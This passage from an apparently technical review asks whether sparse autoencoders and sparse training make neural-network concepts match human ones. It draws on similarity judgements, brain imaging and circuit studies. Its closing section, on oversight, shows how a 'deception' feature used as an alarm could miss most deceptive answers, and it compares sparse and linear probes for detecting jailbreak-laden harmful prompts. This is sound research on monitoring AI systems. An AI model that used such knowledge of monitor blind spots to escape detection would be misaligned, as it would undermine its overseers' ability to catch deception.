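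The network's embedding and the human one had the same sparsity and non-negativity constraints and almost the same number of dimensions, yet their contents differed. This fits poorly with the idea that sparsity leads to human concepts. Dimensions that raters could not interpret accounted for 8% of the variance in the network's embedding, compared with 4% in the human one. Mahner and colleagues conclude that sparse, non-negative dimensions are not necessarily interpretable.

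Some of the difference may come from the task rather than the concepts. VGG-16 was trained only to name categories, whereas a person judging similarity can draw on knowledge of what objects are for. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may also rely on visual properties when they simply recognise an object.

Newer networks do not necessarily have more human-like features. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre fitted the same kind of SAE to six vision models and tested the features on 228 people. Participants saw pictures illustrating a feature, then clicked where they expected it in a new photograph. The chance score was 50%. Features from a standard network trained on labelled categories scored 86%, while those from DINOv2, which learned without labels, scored 71%.

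Across the six models, this score had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's agreement with people on the odd-one-out task for everyday objects. Agreement about fine visual resemblance did not predict the score. Six models are very few for a correlation, and the result was barely statistically significant. But the method of making features sparse was nearly the same for all six, so the differences in how well people could use the features probably came from the models.

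### Language models on the same task

Researchers can also compare language models with human odd-one-out choices, although these models process text about the objects instead of images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. They used the model's activity just before its answer as its representation of the concept. Similarities between these representations predicted 52.4% of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

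The people in that dataset had looked at photographs, while the model had learned only from text, with no sparsity enforced on its representations. A model can therefore agree fairly well with human judgements without enforced sparsity, as the data view predicts.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2025) combined behavioural tests of language models with brain imaging. According to Xinhua (2025), the researchers extracted 66 dimensions from the models' behaviour, and these correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that specialise in particular categories. Multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text, agreed with people's choices more often than other models did.

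A widely used embedding of the human choices also has 66 dimensions. This match means little, because the number depends on the strength of the penalty, the cut-off for discarding weak dimensions and the amount of data. Three studies using human choices alone found 49, 66 and 68 dimensions.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models to find out what makes a model's representations match human ones more or less closely. They asked each model 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third. They built a 30-dimensional map of 128 objects from each model's answers, then rotated and scaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible.

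Instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good fit. Models with wider internal layers also fitted better. Training on images made no difference by itself, but it was associated with a slightly worse fit once the researchers controlled for other factors. This seems to contradict Du and colleagues' result for multimodal models, but the two teams tested different models with different measures, and few of the 77 models had learned from images. General ability didn't guarantee a good fit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fitted the human map less well than some open models with much lower test scores, and FastText fitted it surprisingly well.

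Studdiford and colleagues built the models' maps without a sparsity penalty, and they report that their method arranges objects in much the same way as the sparse one. Sparsity therefore seems to matter little for which objects end up close together, but it does provide a particular set of axes that people can try to name.

Designers can also train a model to match human judgements more closely. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, identified which of the 66 human dimensions had most influenced each choice and had a language model write a short justification based on that dimension. They then trained three sizes of the multimodal model Qwen3-VL on the justifications and choices. The trained models gave the human answer for 56–57% of about 450,000 new triplets, a higher share than before training. Their scores rose on one general test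 and fell slightly on another.

The dimensions in this experiment came from a sparse embedding, but the training also used the human choices. The improvement therefore does not show that sparsity would have the same effect without human data. Similarly, AlignSAE's match came from its labels.

### How overlapping storage can hide agreement

Two networks that contain the same features could still get a low score on a measure that pairs up individual neurons. If the networks store those features in different overlapping arrangements, no neuron in one has a good counterpart in the other. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the score.

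Suppose each neuron in one network responds to a single feature, while each neuron in the other mixes $n$ independent features equally. If all features have a variance of 1, the mixing neuron needs a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on each to have a variance of 1 as well:

$$y = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{correlation of } y \text{ with } z_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With three features the correlation is 0.58, and with four it is 0.5, even though neither network is missing any features. The correlation also falls if both networks mix features but group them differently. If one network pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, each neuron shares only one feature with its best match, and the correlation is again 0.5. An SAE that recovered the original features from both networks would bring the correlation back to 1.

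Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair had different random starts, and the researchers confirmed that they arranged their shared features differently. With 16 or 32 neurons, SAE features matched much better across the two networks than neurons did. With 8 neurons the match got worse. The researchers suspect that the 8-neuron networks had room for only a few features and kept different ones.

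An SAE has more units than the network it describes, so its features might match better simply because there are more to choose from. To control for this, Longon and colleagues used SAEs with the same design but random, untrained weights, which keeps the sparsity but removes the learning. They did not include a trained dictionary of the same size with no limit on how many features are active. That control would show how much the sparsity itself contributes, as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' editing test.

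Results were more mixed in full-size networks. Longon and colleagues trained two copies each of ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, and a vision transformer, a newer design. SAE features matched better between copies than neurons did in the deep layers of both networks, but worse in ResNet50's middle layer. They suggest that the simpler features in that layer overlap less, so the SAE has little to separate and its errors outweigh its benefits.

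They also used linear regression to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of all the units in the other. One copy's SAE features generally predicted the other copy's neurons better than the first copy's neurons did. But SAE features mostly predicted the other copy's SAE features worse than neurons predicted neurons. They did better only in the small networks with 32 neurons.

The researchers attribute this result to redundant features and to errors that build up when both networks' activations go through an SAE. That may be right, but the result fits poorly with the claim that each SAE finds the features the two networks share. If both SAEs had found those features, it should have been easy to predict one set from the other.

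#### Agreement across many models

Scores that compare whole layers have a similar weakness, because they depend on how each network arranges its features across neurons as well as on which features it has. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect for several standard measures. If two networks each store the same $n$ features in $m$ neurons, in unrelated random arrangements, the expected score on two of these measures is roughly $m/(m+n)$. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, that is about 0.09, even though the networks have identical features. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher than this if they have more neurons.

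The score is this low only when the arrangements are unrelated. Liu and colleagues note that brains may be an exception, since some kinds of tuning, such as cells selective for faces, recur across individuals and species.

They also tested pairs of vision models from the DINO and CLIP families. For most pairs and layers, one model's sparse features predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. However, they had trained the SAEs jointly, requiring each model's sparse code to reconstruct the activity of both models. This training could have created some of the agreement.

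In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) avoided this problem by training a separate SAE for each model. They compared 30 sets of representations from models of text, images or both, using the overlap between nearest neighbours, the measure used to support the Platonic hypothesis. The overlap was usually greater for sparse features than for the original activity, most clearly between text and images. Most exceptions were weak and involved models that handle the same kind of data.

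Their explanation resembles the shared-structure view. Each object has a few attributes, and every good model represents which ones are present, but models differ in the directions and strengths they assign to those attributes. A sparse code keeps the information about which attributes are present and discards their directions.

Some of the gain may come from removing what most items have in common, which would make the remaining differences easier to compare. When Bangachev and colleagues subtracted each model's average activity and rescaled the result, agreement rose for every pair of models, even without sparsity. An SAE can have a similar effect because its constant term can absorb the average. The researchers also removed shared activity by discarding any sparse feature that was active on more than a tenth of the items.

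Agreement between text models was also higher for common words than for rare ones. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a model has seen fewer examples of a rare word. We would also expect this difference if agreement depends on how much data the models share.

### Predicting brain responses

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. To compare a model with a brain, researchers usually present the same pictures or sentences to both, then fit a weighted sum of the model's unit activations to each voxel's response. They test the fit on pictures or sentences they didn't use for fitting.

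Longon and colleagues used brain recordings from four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. They predicted the responses of voxels in the high-level visual cortex, first from a network's neurons and then from its SAE features. For the person whose results they present in full, SAE features improved the prediction by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The results for the other three were much the same. They suggest that sparse features are closer than the network's neurons to what the brain uses, because the SAEs had never been trained on brain data.

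They acknowledge that the SAE may have built new representations instead of uncovering existing ones. An SAE feature is zero until its score is high enough, so a weighted sum of SAE features can follow a curved relationship that a weighted sum of neurons can't. Some of the 13.9% could come from that extra flexibility. Ordinary models of how brain neurons fire also include such a threshold, so it is hard to say whether this would count against the result or partly explain it.

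*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) found that sparse features did not improve predictions of brain responses to language. The study used recordings from eight people who listened to 200 sentences, and compared predictions from the activity of Gemma-2-2B with predictions from the features of two published SAEs. Features from a nested Matryoshka SAE predicted voxel responses about as well as the dense activity did, while features from an ordinary JumpReLU SAE did somewhat worse.

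The sparse features had the advantage that people could interpret them. The method picked an average of 18 nested features per voxel from about 32,000 candidates, and often picked the same ones in different people. For instance, a feature for places and scenes, presumably with a negative weight, helped predict 156 of the 160 voxels that the team had chosen for their response to abstract sentences. The features also suggested that a previously uncharacterised group of voxels responds to content about people.

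Other results show why a feature that predicts brain responses well need not be a concept that humans and the model share. In some voxels, which respond mainly to how hard a sentence is to process, a single measure of how unexpected the words were predicted responses as well as any set of model features. Two of the SAE features that often predicted responses merely tracked the number of tokens in the sentence.

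The most general features of the nested SAE, those in its smallest dictionary, explained brain responses best. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that the match involves the main content of the model's representations. This kind of evidence gives little support to the thousands of finer features, including many of the most striking ones in large dictionaries. However, fMRI may be unable to detect such fine distinctions even if the brain makes them, because the data cover only 200 sentences and each voxel pools many neurons.

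#### Matching features to visual areas

Several teams have matched single features with parts of the visual system. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) assigned each voxel the SAE feature whose activity was most similar to the voxel's own across the same photographs. The best similarity was 0.76, and the assigned features followed the known divisions between visual areas. *SAEs-BrainMap*, presented at a 2026 conference, uses brain activity to find features that correspond to particular brain regions.

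The maximum of 0.76 is less impressive than it sounds because it is the best result from a huge number of feature–voxel pairs. Korznikov and colleagues found with random dictionaries that some feature in a large set will match almost any target by chance. The features also follow the boundaries between visual areas, which is better evidence because we wouldn't expect chance matches to do so.

*Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) uses sparsity differently, to explain predictions of brain responses. The dense features of vision models such as DINO already predict these responses very well. The paper rewrites those features as sparse combinations of visual patterns, so that researchers can see which parts of an image drive the predicted response in each brain region.

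*BrainExplore* (2025) applies an SAE to the brain recordings themselves. SAEs need a lot of data, and only about 10,000 measured responses were available, so the researchers added about 120,000 responses that a model had predicted from images. A feature in the resulting "brain" dictionary could therefore have come from the model, which makes this a less direct test of whether brains and machines share sparse features than it might seem.

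E and colleagues also compared their models with brain recordings and report that training on human judgements made the models' activity more similar to the brain's. Their map of the change shows only where similarity increased, because they considered the decreases negligible and set them all to almost zero.

### Revealing agreement or causing it

If SAE features match a brain or another model better than the network's neurons do, either the agreement was already there but hard to see, or the SAE added it. The small networks with known features are good evidence that agreement can be hidden. But to show that sparsity makes machine concepts converge on human ones, a study would have to show that sparsity changes what a network learns, not just that it makes what the network has learned easier to see.

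To show that enforced sparsity brings machine concepts closer to human ones, researchers would have to vary only sparsity, then measure the match with human concepts. None of these comparisons does so. Replacing neurons with SAE features changes the number of units and adds a threshold as well as sparsity. Bangachev and colleagues used different levels of sparsity, with 32 active features for text models and 128 for image models, but they chose the level to suit the type of data, so the effect of sparsity cannot be separated from the effect of data type.

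Rocchi and colleagues came closest to answering this report's question by testing different sparsity levels. However, they changed only the dictionary, and they used human labels as the standard rather than people's judgements of similarity.

The odd-one-out data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train two networks on the same photographs to the same accuracy, limiting the number of active units in only one of them. They could then simulate millions of choices from each, as Mahner and colleagues did for VGG-16. If enforced sparsity produces human concepts, the sparse network's choices should agree with people's more often than the other network's do, and its "animal" dimension should be less likely to include cages.

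## Whether training under sparsity changes what a model learns

Researchers have already run part of that experiment on language models, by training models whose activity or weights had to be sparse and comparing them with dense ones. This is a stronger test than fitting a dictionary after training, because a dictionary cannot change what a model has learned. If enforced sparsity makes machine concepts more human, the sparse models' concepts should be closer to human ones than the dense models' are.

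### Softmax linear units

Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers contain neurons that process each token separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons in each MLP layer compete. If $x_i$ is the input to neuron $i$, its output becomes

$$x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

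The fraction is the neuron's share of a fixed total, and the neurons with the largest inputs get nearly all of it. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. Training should therefore tend to give each feature its own neuron.

With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The team restored performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. Some of the researchers then spent a minute or two examining each of 600 neurons, without knowing which kind of model each came from. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models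 of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

The normalisation step partly undid the competition by scaling weak activity back up, so features spread over many neurons could still pass through. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after normalisation its weak activations were much more often responses to something else. The team also lost confidence in its measure, because a neuron can seem to respond to one thing when strongly active and still respond to unrelated things when weakly active. Part of a model can therefore become readable while the model still uses another part that researchers don't see.

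### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues restricted the weights instead, keeping only the largest and setting the rest to zero. They lowered the number kept over roughly the first half of training. Training still updates the zeroed weights, so one can return if an update makes it large enough. They also tried to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons would become permanently inactive.

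This should discourage superposition, which requires more weights. Layers in a transformer read from and write to a shared list of numbers, called residual channels. A neuron needs ten weights to read a concept that is spread over ten channels, but only one if the concept has its own channel.

The researchers trained the models to predict the next token in Python code. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. To see how a model does a task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of the model's parts that can do it.

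For each task, they attached an on–off switch to every node, meaning every neuron, every attention channel, and every point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Switching a node off froze it at its average activity over the training text. They then searched for switch settings that kept the task loss low with as few nodes on as possible, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

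### One circuit in full

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. It begins with two neurons in an early MLP layer. One is active on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.

A later attention head then uses both neurons to help predict the closing mark. An attention head computes a key and a value for each earlier token and a query for the current token. It copies mostly the values of tokens whose keys match the query. In this case, the first neuron supplies the key, which lets the head find the opening mark. The second supplies the value, so the head copies whether that mark was single or double. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

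Any programmer would recognise both concepts. This is also one of the cleanest cases. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the six channels in a circuit for nested lists have 283. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes keep the same meaning across the whole training text.

The circuit for nested lists determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It tracks nesting depth, as people do, but where a person would probably count the brackets, the model marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. Two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did.

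Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so by this test the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### The price of sparse weights

For a model of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better. This suggests building very large models whose weights are almost all zero.

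The obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose units that can handle scattered weights.

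Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. Their circuits for harder tasks were also less clean, with some concepts spread over several nodes that were also used for other things. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way, but they hope for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

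### Do the circuits show what the model does?

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits again looked readable, but the researcher found several signs that they did not reflect what the full model was doing.

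One test used a nonsense version of a task in which the model continues a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model had learned to do this, yet the search found a circuit that did it with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes where the original task needed about 10. With thousands of switches to set, a search can evidently build a mechanism out of parts that the model uses for other things.

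Nodes also changed roles. One node was negative on women's names in the circuit but positive on men's names in the full model. In another case, an attention head focused on the name in the full model but attended equally to every word in the circuit.

The most worrying test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The circuit search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both people are men or both are women. The full model got 81% of those sentences right, but many of the circuits got almost none right, so they must have been using a method that cannot explain the model's success.

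These results count against the method used to find circuits more than against sparse training, as the researcher says. In the replication, the researcher also switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of to their average. This gave smaller circuits, but the researcher came to suspect that it also made them less faithful. Someone who studies how to split a model's weights into components reported similar trouble in a reply. If the search can choose exactly which nodes to remove, it can choose ones whose effects cancel out. This person recommended removing random subsets of the discarded nodes, or subsets chosen to do the most damage.

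Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Part of that test replaces the activity of discarded nodes with their activity on other inputs instead of an average. Their best evidence of faithfulness is that the nested-list circuit correctly predicted a mistake the full model would make, which an invented mechanism would be unlikely to do. The figure of one-sixteenth is less secure and needs to be measured again with a better search.

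### Reading single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules, in code, describing where that weight matters, and the researchers tested the best rule on new text.

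Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and the rule is "the token is a digit". If restoring the weight only on digits leaves a rise of 0.0002, that removes 80% of the increase. If restoring it only on the other tokens leaves a rise of 0.0009, that removes 10%. The weight counts as interpretable if restoring it where the rule applies removes at least 75% of the increase, restoring it elsewhere removes at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. A stricter version requires the weight to pass reliably on average over ten more samples of text.

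| Model | Passed on new text | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories (from the replication) | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (from the replication) | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 5% | 0.4% |

These percentages leave out the weights held at zero. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. Between them, the stricter test widens the gap from about two to one to about six to one. Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, although most of the nonzero ones still have no description that passes.

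However, the descriptions are far from most human concepts. They usually concern a single token, such as whether it is "import" or "from", and they cover when a weight matters but not what it does. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, but its input weights handle one-, two- and three-digit numbers separately. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so a weight with a more meaningful role would fail the test.

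### Ordinary neurons may be sparse enough

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge an assumption behind the case for enforcing sparsity, that dense models are hard to read without it. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers *like*". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, which is close to the number of SAE features needed.

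Earlier comparisons measured the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions have already mixed, which is part of why they favoured SAEs. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs.

Some of these neurons also have recognisable roles. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, including a group for Texas. Suppressing that group made the model name the capitals of other states.

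The neurons in a small circuit may not each represent a clean concept, since a neuron that matters for verbs may do something unrelated elsewhere. Arora and colleagues concede that their circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The reply to the replication also raises the untested possibility that cancelling effects make results like these look better than they are. Even so, a dense model's layout seems more orderly than the usual argument for SAEs suggests.

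### New concepts or a tidier layout

Sparse training could make a model easier to read by leading it to learn concepts closer to ours, which would be convergence on human concepts. But the model might also become easier to read without converging, if it learns the same concepts as a dense model and stores them more neatly.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) come closest to varying sparsity alone. They trained small models on children's stories, including a sparse one in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active on any token. For 100 neurons from each model, they had a language model describe the neuron, then tested how well the description predicted whether the neuron would be active on new text. The accuracy was 87% for the sparse model, 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, and 67% for a dense model with just as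 many neurons. Guessing would give 50%. So sparsity made the neurons easier to describe, and extra width cannot explain the difference.

A further experiment shows that this settles little about concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one sparse layer, which it did fairly accurately. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. One combined neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they", and for expressions of time. So a layer that can be understood neuron by neuron can be closely imitated by one that can't. The experiment doesn't show that dense models trained on text alone learn the same features, because this dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one.

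Gao and colleagues also compared sparse and dense models that were not copies. The tokens that were hard to predict were the same for both, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different seeds. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the sparse and dense models process nesting in a similar way. The evidence from hard tokens is weaker, since some tokens are hard for any model to predict.

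They also trained a sparse model together with translation layers, called bridges, that convert its activity into a dense model's and back. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. This suggests that the dense model has something that works like the same concept. But training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, so the result cannot show what a sparse model would have learned alone.

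On balance, the evidence suggests that training under sparsity tidies a model's layout rather than changing what it learns, though most of it comes from small models and simple tasks. None of these studies compared how a model sorts things with how people do. They measured circuit size or how easily a person or a language model could describe the parts, and both can improve when only the layout does.

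To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train sparse and dense models on the same text, from several seeds, until they predict it equally well. They could then compare individual neurons with human categories, a measurement that depends on the layout. They would also need a measurement that doesn't depend on it, such as giving each model a few members of an unfamiliar category and checking whether it extends the category to the same new cases as people do. If sparsity only tidies the layout, sparse models should score higher than dense ones on only the first measurement. If it makes the concepts more human, they should score higher on both.

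An SAE would be a poor way to make the comparison. When Korznikov and colleagues fitted one to their sparse layer, with the correct dictionary size and number of active features, the SAE's directions had an average similarity of only 0.47 to the real ones. Comparing distances between words would be safer, but overlapping storage can change those distances even when two models have the same features. Comparing how the models handle new cases avoids both problems.

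Training with sparse activity takes much less compute than training with sparse weights, so a small version of this test is already possible. Korznikov and colleagues have released 35 models that share their training text and random seed and differ only in how many neurons they have and how many can be active. The training text consists only of children's stories, but these cover animals, food and families, categories on which people's judgements are easy to collect.

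## Whether the match is close enough for oversight

People who oversee AI systems today have to work with large dense models and whatever features they can find in them. A feature matches a human concept closely enough for them if they can act on its label without being badly misled. How close the match must be depends on the job. Someone investigating a model needs a few good leads, while someone guarding against deception needs to catch nearly every case.

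### What an overseer needs from a feature

An overseer can rely on a "deception" feature as an alarm only if it has high recall (the share of deceptive cases on which it fires) and high precision (the share of its firings that fall on deceptive cases), even on unfamiliar inputs. The dictionary as a whole also has to represent nearly all the activity that matters, because the overseer will get no warning of activity that no feature represents.

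The strongest activations, which researchers usually read to label a feature, reveal only part of its precision and nothing about its recall. Imagine that a model gives 10,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, and that the feature behaves like this:

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest activations | 20 | 0 |
| 30 weaker activations | 10 | 20 |
| No activation | 70 | 9,880 |

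A researcher who reads the 20 strongest examples finds deception in every one and labels the feature "deception". Over all 50 firings, though, precision is 60% and recall is only 30%. If the overseer set a threshold so that only the 20 strongest activations raised the alarm, precision would be perfect, but the alarm would miss 80 of the 100 deceptive answers. It would still classify 99.2% of all answers correctly, but that is barely better than the 99% for an alarm that never went off.

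The misses are also hard to find. Only about one in 142 of the answers without an activation is deceptive, so an overseer who read 100 of them at random would have a roughly even chance of finding no deception. The misses also may not be random. Under absorption, a narrower feature for insurance fraud could fire on lies about insurance claims while the general feature stays off, so the alarm would miss that whole category of lie.

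The same feature would be useful to an investigator, because 30 real examples among 50 are plenty to show that the model deceives people and to start asking why. Distinguishing between these two jobs explains much of the mixed record of sparse autoencoders.

### Comparison with a dictionary built from labels

If an SAE has no good feature for a concept, either the SAE has failed or the model doesn't represent the concept in a usable way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) separated these possibilities by first building a dictionary from human labels and checking that it worked (*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*).

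They used the small version of GPT-2 and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had shown roughly how GPT-2 does this. It detects the repeated name, rules it out and copies the other one. Makelov and colleagues therefore labelled each sentence with the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order in which the two names first appear. They made one feature for each possible value of each label. For example, the feature for "Mary" as the answer is

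$$u_{\text{Mary}} = (\text{mean activity when the answer is Mary}) - (\text{mean activity over all sentences})$$

Subtracting $u_{\text{Mary}}$ from GPT-2's activity and adding $u_{\text{John}}$ changed the answer from Mary to John. Edits like this changed the intended property and had little effect on the others, so the activity contains these human categories in a form people can use.

They then tried the same edits with SAEs, removing one feature and adding another. Ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty, trained on sentences from this task, kept enough information for GPT-2 to do the task but gave much worse control over its answers. Two newer designs, top-k and gated SAEs, came close to the labelled dictionary. An SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values did significantly worse, so the learned directions mattered here.

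This is one of the better results for sparse features, but an overseer would rarely have the same conditions. The successful SAEs were trained only on sentences from this task, and the top-k version had three active features to match the three labels. Ordinary SAEs trained on general web text did worse. The newer SAEs also came closest when a program picked the features that moved the activity nearest to its target, regardless of what those features meant. They were less competitive when the researchers picked features by how well they fitted the human label, which is the only way an overseer who relies on labels can pick them.

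### Comparisons with simple classifiers

An overseer who already knows which concept to look for can train a linear probe, so an SAE is worth using for that concept only if it offers something the probe lacks.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for such an advantage in sparse probing, where a classifier uses only a few SAE features. They tested four conditions that make ordinary probing difficult: few examples, many more examples of one class than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes sometimes outperformed other probes on individual datasets. But when the team combined SAE probes with other methods, no combination consistently beat the best combinations they could build without SAEs.

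The SAEs had at first seemed good at exposing flaws in datasets. One feature predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as the labels in a standard dataset did, because so many of those labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues later got similar results with simple methods that used no SAE. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, although reducing it is a main goal in designing new SAEs.

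#### Detecting harmful intent

Detecting harmful requests is closer to what an overseer does. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tried it with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected sparse features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples than a probe that uses all of the model's activity.

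The researchers made the task hard on purpose. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, extra text meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained an alarming request, but only as text for an innocent task, such as counting its words. The unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

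The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not separate the training examples. A probe with about 20 features separated them and also worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

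The sparse features failed on the third requirement, where the team had expected them to do best. Smith and colleagues also mention Apollo Research's work on detecting deceptive behaviour, in which linear probes again beat SAE probes. In a similar comparison at Anthropic, SAEs did slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. The SAE probes in that comparison used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes don't systematically beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

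The features may have done worse because the SAEs learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Another possibility is that an SAE represents accidental patterns just as well as it represents the real signs of harm, so limiting a probe to a few features doesn't make it more likely to use the right ones. Smith and colleagues also consider that Gemma may have no basic concept of harmful intent, and that the linear probe detects it by combining many concepts.

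The last explanation matters most for whether sparsity leads to human concepts. If it is right, even a dictionary that perfectly recovered the model's own units would lack a feature for something people urgently want to detect. A commenter on the team's post about sparse probing similarly argues that the poor results are consistent with SAEs faithfully capturing the model's concepts instead of the ones we want. The commenter finds little comfort in this, since it still makes SAEs much less useful in practice.

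In *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, the AI company Goodfire objects that such tests mostly use well-defined tasks with good labels and test data similar to the training data, so they may understate the value of SAEs in the real world. This is a fair complaint about sparse probing in general, but it doesn't fit the two main negative results well, because Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately tested bad labels and unfamiliar data, and Smith and colleagues designed their test around unfamiliar prompts.

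#### Changing behaviour

Overseers also want to correct a model. One way is steering, which changes the model's output by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares SAE steering with other ways to change a model's output. SAEs did worse than several simple alternatives, including asking for the desired concept in the prompt.

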